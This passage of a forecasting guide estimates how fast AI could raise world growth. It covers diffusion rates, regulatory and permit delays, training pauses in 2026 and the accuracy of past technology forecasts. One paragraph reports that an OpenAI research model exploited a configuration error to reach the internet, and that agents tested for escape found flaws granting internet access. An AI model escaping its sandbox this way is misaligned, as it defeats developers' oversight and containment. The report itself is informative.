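In the running example, a large gain has to arrive within a single year. If the elasticity is 0.5 and ordinary growth of 3% continues, AI would have to eliminate the cost of work worth about 21% of world output within that year. If the same gain took five years, it would add less than 5% a year.

The S-shaped curve shows how fast AI would have to spread for growth to reach 30% in some year. If AI will eventually double world output, it would have to go from 10% to 90% of its full effect in about three years, ten times as fast as the electric motor spread through American factories. If AI will eventually multiply output tenfold, going from 10% to 90% could take about ten years. But in that case, starting from 1% of the full effect, growth would reach 30% only after seven or eight years, which is too late for 2031.

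Current figures on firms don't suggest that AI will spread that fast. AI that can adapt itself to each workplace could change this, but it would have to arrive early enough to affect the whole world's output by 2031, including that of farms, building sites and hospitals. An evaluator who has raised the probability because of the research feedback loop should therefore reverse much of the increase. The starting probability of about 1% doesn't need this correction, because it is based on a growth record that already includes the slow spread of earlier technologies.

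## What laws, permits and deliberate pauses add to the delay

Reorganising a firm takes time, and many changes also need official permission. People on both sides of the argument mention regulation without saying how many months it adds. An evaluator can roughly estimate the delay from past cases, provided they do so separately for each change.

### Estimating official delay

1. Describe one change in one place, such as a new data centre in Texas.
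2. List every approval it needs and who grants it.
3. Find out how long each approval has usually taken, counting applicants who are still waiting as well as those who succeeded.
4. Mark which steps can run at the same time, and find the longest chain of steps that cannot.
5. Work out how long the project would take if it needed no approvals, and subtract that from the longest chain.
6. Ask who could waive or tighten each approval, what pressure would make them do it, and how likely that is.

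This invented timetable for a data centre shows why the fourth and fifth steps matter:

| Step | Months | Can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning approval | 6 | at once |
| Grid study and approval | 12 | after zoning |
| Building power lines | 24 | after grid approval |
| Air permit for gas generators | 9 | after zoning |
| Building the data centre | 18 | after the air permit |

The approvals take 27 months in total, but the air permit and the grid study run at the same time. The longest chain is zoning, grid approval and power lines, which takes 42 months. Without approvals, the company would finish in 24 months, when the power lines were ready. The approvals therefore add 18 months. If the company could run the site entirely on its own generators, it would finish after 33 months. A good estimate includes the probability of that workaround.

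### Medicines and vaccines

Medicines have some of the best-documented delays. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen, in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), calculated average times for new drugs:

| Stage | Usual purpose | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 to start of phase 2 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | 20 |
| Start of phase 2 to start of phase 3 | Signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | 30 |
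| Start of phase 3 to application | Proof of benefit, often in thousands of patients | 31 |
| Application to approval | Review by the regulator | 16 |

The whole path takes about eight years (97 months), and only about 12% of the drugs that start it reach approval. The regulator's review takes 16 of those months, so approving every application on arrival would shorten the path by about a sixth. The law also requires the trials, but doctors would want many of them anyway to learn whether patients live longer, which takes years. The law therefore adds between 16 and 97 months, depending on how much testing companies would do voluntarily.

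On this timetable, a drug that entered its first human trial in January 2027 would go on sale in early 2035. That is too late to affect the cancer death rate in 2031, the subject of one of the running example's additional questions. Some cancer drugs arrive sooner, because US regulators can approve them based on early signs such as shrinking tumours.

Covid-19 vaccines went through the same stages in under 11 months. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their vaccine in people in April and started their large trial in late July. They applied to the US regulator on 20 November and received emergency authorisation three weeks later. Britain had already authorised the vaccine on 2 December.

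This was possible partly because the companies overlapped the phases of the trials and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether they would work, so factories could start production early. Researchers had also spent years on the underlying technology. Infections were so common that a trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases in less than four months. A trial for a disease that develops slowly could not have been so short, however great the political pressure. The US regulator still required about two months of observation after the second dose.

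Rivalry between countries can loosen rules further. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun. Accidents tighten rules. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, most of them outside the United States, Congress began in 1962 to require proof that a new medicine works, in addition to proof that it is safe.

### Driverless cars

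Companies that run driverless taxis need permission in each place they enter. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Arizona required little more than a written statement that the cars obeyed the law, while California required a series of permits from two agencies. Waymo received its first permit to test in California without a driver in October 2018, but could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023.

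Comparing the two places gives a rough upper limit of about two years and ten months on the delay from California's stricter rules. Some of that gap exists because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on. The comparison also leaves out any delay that both states imposed. But it is better evidence of regulatory delay than the 14 years between the start of the project and the San Francisco service, because the company spent most of those years making the cars work.

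Regulators can withdraw permission quickly. On 2 October 2023 a car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the company had withheld information. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits, so the accident did not shut down the whole industry.

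### Power for data centres

Grid connections were slow before politicians intervened. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 had typically applied for a connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Data centres use power rather than supply it, but they also need grid studies and new lines.

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres' power and water use, and a pause on new grid connections until the audit was complete. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, postponed its first group study of these requests. It also stopped giving data centres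 that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power. But gas generators need air permits, and on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed issuing them eight weeks later, on 16 November. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX then received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre.

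The grid pause has lasted longer. ERCOT said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). By 28 November there was no public sign that connections had resumed, and regulators planned to discuss the findings on 17 December (The National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). If they lift the pause that day, it will have lasted four and a half months.

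The pause on approvals may last much longer, because Abbott lost re-election in November. The winner, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The next regular session of the Texas legislature runs from January to the end of May 2027, so if she keeps that promise, the pause could last ten months or more.

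The pause has held up far less than 474 gigawatts. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from the first study. Many requests were speculative, and a pause delays only the projects that would otherwise have gone ahead. Companies can also build in other states, although New York began its own year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

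### Where rules bind and how they change

Rules cause the longest delays for physical products, which can injure people or overload a shared system, and for work that only licensed professionals can legally do, such as prescribing drugs. A firm can usually use AI to write its internal software without anyone's permission.

AI research is in the same position as that firm. METR's researchers found no convincing evidence that shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms would significantly hold Anthropic back within 12 months, though they warned they might have missed something (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Permits can still slow the research feedback loop by limiting the electricity supply, but that limit takes longer to have an effect because companies already run large data centres.

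Rules for AI can also be delayed. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to document how the systems work, manage their risks and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A forecaster who had expected the duties to slow AI in hiring from August 2026 would have been 16 months too early. The same law tightened other rules by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

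The United States may add an approval step for the most advanced models. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he proposed legislation that would also limit how quickly AI can take over its own development. Congress could instead override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees for frontier AI (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). An evaluator should assign each outcome a probability instead of assuming that today's rules will last until 2031.

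### Deliberate pauses in 2026

A decision to stop training more capable models needs a separate estimate from permit delays, because a few companies or governments can make that decision suddenly and it affects every later product.

OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking (80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026)). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws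 that let them reach the internet, which OpenAI says it repaired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its CEO, Amodei, said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend), and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also quotes him calling a complete halt to progress "infeasible and undesirable".

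In its share-offering document of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in the document would carry legal risk, but points out that the company kept releasing products in the meantime.

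Pauses of this length barely affect a five-year forecast. A company that trained models for only ten months in every twelve would need 29 months to complete 24 months of training. These pauses are also far shorter than the six months suggested earlier as the threshold for a deliberate slowdown.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose each new model makes research 10% faster. Waiting 14 days to use it would then delay progress by just over one day, and waiting 90 days would delay it by about eight. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 45 days. Such a rule would therefore add little delay until the feedback loop is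 strong.

### Calls to slow down and the US government's answer

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They said companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not yet exist.

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated, and Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) attributes his refusal largely to competition with China. His administration has instead negotiated a voluntary accord with six companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls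 in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The published commitments cover monitoring and internal controls but do not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

This refusal is good evidence about 2027 but weaker about 2031. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor will be in office for almost three of the five years in the running example. Lotz also reports that power in Washington will shift after the November elections and that demands for restrictions are growing.

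### Putting a probability on a slowdown

Past pauses give a rough idea of what is possible. Biologists voluntarily stopped some genetic experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules about seven months later, at the 1975 Asilomar conference. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld money for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Other attempts have failed. In March 2023, signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but the leading companies did not pause.

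Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back as the scientists at Asilomar did. That makes a long voluntary pause less likely than precedents such as Asilomar suggest, though a government could compel companies to pause.

The list is so short and varied that it is easier to ask what would trigger a slowdown. Garekar judges significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident, so a forecaster can start by estimating the chance of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance of a major AI accident by 2030, a 40% chance of a binding slowdown if it happens, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a binding slowdown is then 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 14%. Separating the inputs shows how new evidence would change the estimate. For example, a major accident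 would raise it from 14% to 40%.

As with the earlier conditional forecasts, the probability of a pause should be higher if AI advances quickly, because fast progress makes accidents and public alarm more likely. A forecaster also has to define a pause. On 10 October the betting site Polymarket showed a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), but people could disagree about whether postponing a training run that has not started counts.

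The effect of a slowdown depends on who joins it and what it covers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slowdown in the United States alone would therefore probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, but not necessarily stop them. As 80,000 Hours points out, businesses could keep finding uses for existing models even if nobody built a more powerful one. A training pause would slow the research feedback loop much more than the spread of existing AI.

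In the running example, delays from laws, permits and deliberate pauses should, like slow diffusion, mainly reduce any increase that comes from AI's expected effects. An unusually long slowdown would reduce that increase further.

### Why benefits may wait longer than harms

Approval rules delay people who follow them, but not criminals. A hospital has to wait for regulators to approve an AI-designed drug, while a criminal can use AI to break into a bank without anyone's approval. Suppose an AI system in 2027 could help design both a drug and a dangerous virus. Someone who also had the necessary laboratory skills might release the virus within a year or two, while the drug would reach patients around 2035 if it took the average time.

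Some restrictions delay harms directly. Better protection of model weights makes it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous system, and mandatory tests might stop a company from releasing one. A pause in training delays both the benefits and the dangers of the next model. A permit that delays a medicine for years may not delay an attack, so an evaluator should estimate official delay separately for output, health and safety.

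## How earlier forecasts of rapid change turned out

The deadlines for many forecasts of rapid technological change have passed, so the results give some idea of how large the errors usually are and whether they run in one direction. An evaluator who knows of a consistent bias can correct for it.

### Change expected too soon

In 1958 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Both men knew the field as well as anyone. They had recently helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and they expected rapid progress on other kinds of thinking. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 computers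 could not nurse a patient or even reliably recognise ordinary speech.

We can learn more about forecasts in general from a long list that other people have graded than from one expert's mistakes. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. About 45% passed. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic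 missiles.

How bad this result is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation someone responsible could argue for "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept roughly even bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, calculates that such bets imply probabilities of up to 83%, so the 100 main forecasts should all have been above that. He concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, although they also say in their book that they are not trying to predict the future. If they had given every item 92.5%, their average Brier score would have been 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have got by giving every item 50%.

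The grading seems fairly reliable. The futurist Andy Hines, who had worked with Albright and expected a better result, checked the list himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% were close.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but no more than about half were right in any other field. Albright attributes the difference to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which let forecasters extend an existing trend. But Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicines and daily life would have expected far more than happened. Extending a trend works only if whatever drives it continues. Kay also notes that automated grocery stores were feasible but didn't spread because people didn't want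 them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The 30 years passed in 2023, and the human era has not ended. But Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. Someone could also argue that the means existed in 2023 but nobody had yet used them properly. His essay is therefore weaker evidence of failure than Simon's forecast.

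Unlike most futurists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil attached dates to many specific predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and in 2019. Volunteers who graded the predictions for 2009 judged roughly a third true and a third false, according to comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*. The predictions for 2019 did much worse. The organiser of this second assessment divided them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers graded. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failures involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that make a distant person seem present. Two other failures, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, arguably came true a year later because of the Covid-19 pandemic,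 which had nothing to do with his reasoning.

Kurzweil graded his own forecasts much more kindly. Hines reports that he claimed 78% were exactly right and only 3% wrong. Part of the gap comes from loose wording. He had predicted that people would typically carry a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and defended this partly by counting each core of a multi-core chip as a separate computer. The score also depends on how graders split up the text. One volunteer marked Kurzweil's prediction of "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel as false, then had to mark the next clause, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true. Many of the other statements depend on the same trend in computer chips, so they were likely to succeed or fail together. The percentages show that 20-year forecasts of this kind were mostly wrong, but not whether anyone else would have done better.

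### Change expected too late

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He had a good reason. Physicists broke up atoms by firing particles at them, and the experiments used far more energy than they released because nearly all the particles missed. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a solution. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going.

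The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, and nuclear power stations began to supply the public in the mid-1950s. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he treated its limits as limits on every possible method. Someone who lists today's obstacles to explosive growth could make the same mistake. Three decades after the speech, Kahn and Wiener overestimated nuclear technology when they expected people to mine with nuclear explosives.

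Forecasters can also miss rapid change that has already begun. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters at Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 reported Covid-19 cases worldwide a month later. The World Health Organization's count on 20 March was about 234,000. In February the total was about 76,000, nearly all of it in China, where the outbreak was slowing. Only about 1,100 cases were elsewhere, but they grew to about 153,000 in 29 days, doubling about every four days. This growth was hard to see in the world total because the fast-growing part was small. AI's contribution to world output could be hard to see for the same reason. But many outbreaks that grow quickly at first are brought under control. SARS, for example, ended in 2003 after about 8,000 cases.

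New products can surprise even their makers. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but names computers and wireless telephony as exceptions.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Anyone can argue for or against long-range forecasting by choosing the right examples. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that people who believe in it list predictions that look wise in hindsight, while people who doubt it list embarrassing failures. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 forecasts and 450 came true. Each side could fill a page with 20 examples, but neither page would show that 45% of the forecasts came true.

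Fame makes the problem worse. People quote Rutherford more than the sceptics who correctly dismissed human hibernation, because he was a great physicist who turned out to be wrong. Famous cases can therefore show how forecasters go wrong, but not how often they do.

Muehlhauser looked for a better sample but could not find a large, varied collection of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that somebody had checked properly. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use some time between 1971 and 1991. That could describe the internet in several different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are precise enough to grade. One from 1972 said that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The real figure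 was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but researchers later found no figures for that exact year. Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can check whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Researchers usually can't tell how hard the questions were either, because nobody asked other people the same questions or recorded what a simple rule would have predicted. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since few studies included a plan to check the answers.

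Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to avoid some of these problems. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) set out to verify at least 400 forecasts, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too. The research on superforecasters doesn't provide the missing evidence on long-term forecasts, because most of the questions in the project that identified them covered only one to six months. Philip Tetlock, who led that research, had earlier collected experts' political and economic forecasts over longer periods. Those forecasts were less accurate at about three to five years ahead than at one or two, but the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected.

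Some less rigorous studies use broad samples instead of famous cases. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists did no better in their own subjects than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so doubting every forecast of change would not have been a safe strategy. The study also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting the technology itself.

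Fye (2013) found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which casts doubt on the common belief that technology always takes longer than people expect. But this result can't account for forecasts of events that never happen, since they have no actual date to compare. The study also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Muehlhauser does not find its comparison with random guessing convincing.

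AI forecasters have begun to publish their track records. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following 12 months. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it has graded so far. It attributes the misses to wrong timing more often than to wrong direction. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The people who made these forecasts also graded them, so the partial hits deserve some suspicion.

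### The tournament of 2022

The best controlled evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century.

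*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with a team from their own group, then joined a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Even so, few of them changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Comments on that announcement mention two weaknesses in the sample. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about AI.

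By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
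| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For someone who initially trusted both groups equally, any one of the four results would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in the table would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. Faster progress in language models contributed to all four, so together they may be worth little more than one observation.

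The participants made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times. The errors may have gone in different directions because software can improve as soon as someone finishes a better version, whereas these climate technologies require companies to build expensive plants, often before there is a profitable market. With only two climate measures, this explanation is a guess.

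Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of the participants. But the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

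The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They cannot predict a break in a trend, and in the running example both assign explosive growth a probability of zero.

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The typical expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe before 2100 would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the typical superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. But the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The results, including the one on the olympiad, therefore don't show whether the optimists or the pessimists are right about long-run risk.

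The long-run numbers may also depend on how the organisers worded the questions. In a separate survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in a million") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected because they were more used to probabilities.

### Newer forecasts of AI

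The participants in 2022 made their forecasts just before ChatGPT appeared, so their errors might only reflect how little most people then knew about language models. A survey by the website AI Digest offers a later test. Near the end of 2024 it began asking people to predict AI progress during 2025, and 421 responded. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

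| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
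| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on several tests, too low on others and slightly too high on one. Their largest overestimate was of how much the public would worry. They underestimated revenue the most, partly because many assumed it would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. An accurate forecast of next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that someone's date for a complete transformation is right.

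In October 2026 Todd scored a wider set of forecasts, including those of the LEAP expert panel. He had predicted that AI would score 23% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Most panellists expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and it did so by May. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the total had reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted $225 billion for the leading companies, which he thinks may prove too high.

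AI researchers were furthest off on mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. If the proof is right, the survey's date was about 28 years too late, but full checking could take years. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October, so the researchers' date would look much too late even if this proof failed. He was also too cautious, having given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

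He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated equal steps in a score as equally hard. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After two years it is 32%, but someone who expects it to rise by two percentage points every six months would predict 10%.

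Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad. The AI Digest respondents predicted at the beginning of 2025 that AI would solve 40% of FrontierMath by the end of that year, and they were right. Todd made his forecast seven or eight months after theirs and expected only 32% by the end of 2026. He is also grading forecasts that he made or selected himself, and most of them depend on the same underlying progress. Still, in both his LEAP results and the 2022 tournament, forecasts of AI's performance on tests were too low, and superforecasters predicted lower performance than experts did.

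Forecasts of wider economic effects were much more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in output or employment by now, and there has been none. The no-change rule would have given the same forecast, so this success is less impressive than it sounds. But it means that people who underestimated the technology did not also underestimate its effect on the economy.

Leaders of AI companies tended to err in the other direction, though Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for prominent public claims, with only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 proving correct. AI won olympiad gold, but it did not make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of that year or join the workforce as independent agents. Five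 claims are too few for a reliable success rate, and the site deliberately tracks the most prominent ones.

### Corrections a forecaster can apply

The best-supported correction is to start from the current trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. Simple rules matched or beat individual forecasters in 2022, Fye found quantitative methods best for timing, and the successful part of Kahn and Wiener's list followed existing trends. But this evidence mostly concerns quantities that change gradually. Extending current trends means continued fast gains in AI test scores, but growth of only about 3% a year in world output. Anyone who forecasts 30% growth needs to explain why AI progress will break the trend in output, and how soon.

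Good evidence also supports combining several people's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical participant's, because guesses that are too high partly cancel out guesses that are too low. Combining forecasts doesn't help when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics, so pooling their forecasts would still have given too low a figure.

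Forecasters should correct their predictions of AI capabilities separately from their predictions of the effects. Recent panels should have expected faster AI progress, but raising their forecasts for output and employment by the same amount would have made those forecasts worse. Wise's much older sample also supports separate corrections, because people predicted technology more accurately than its effects. The evidence is only moderate, because revenue is also an economic effect, and it grew faster than most people expected. If AI does surprisingly well at mathematics, forecasters should therefore raise the probability of a better mathematics program much more than the probability of explosive growth.

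Fye's results give little support for adding several years to every technology forecast, as many people automatically do. A wider range of dates is safer than a later one. Adding years makes more sense when the forecaster is an enthusiast, as Kurzweil was. Todd suggests that what AI company leaders promise in six months will take six to 18. If the same ratio held for longer periods, something promised in December 2026 for the end of 2027 would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. Todd's rule of thumb comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress, and nobody has tested it on five-year claims.

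Reviewing old mistakes probably helps too. Dan Luu compared the records of well-known futurists and found that those who never seriously examined their past errors did badly. So did those who applied one big idea to every subject, even when the idea was correct, as with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. His comparison can't prove that reviewing errors makes people more accurate, since careful people may simply be better forecasters. But it takes little effort to write down a probability and the reason for it, and then check both.

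Much less evidence supports choosing a long-range forecaster by short-range results. The 2022 tournament found no useful connection, though 38 questions may be too few to detect a weak one. The running example covers five years, longer than most superforecasters' records but shorter than the tournament's questions about 2100. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, when it will be possible to check whether the people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight.

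## Setting a probability for an unlikely but very large change

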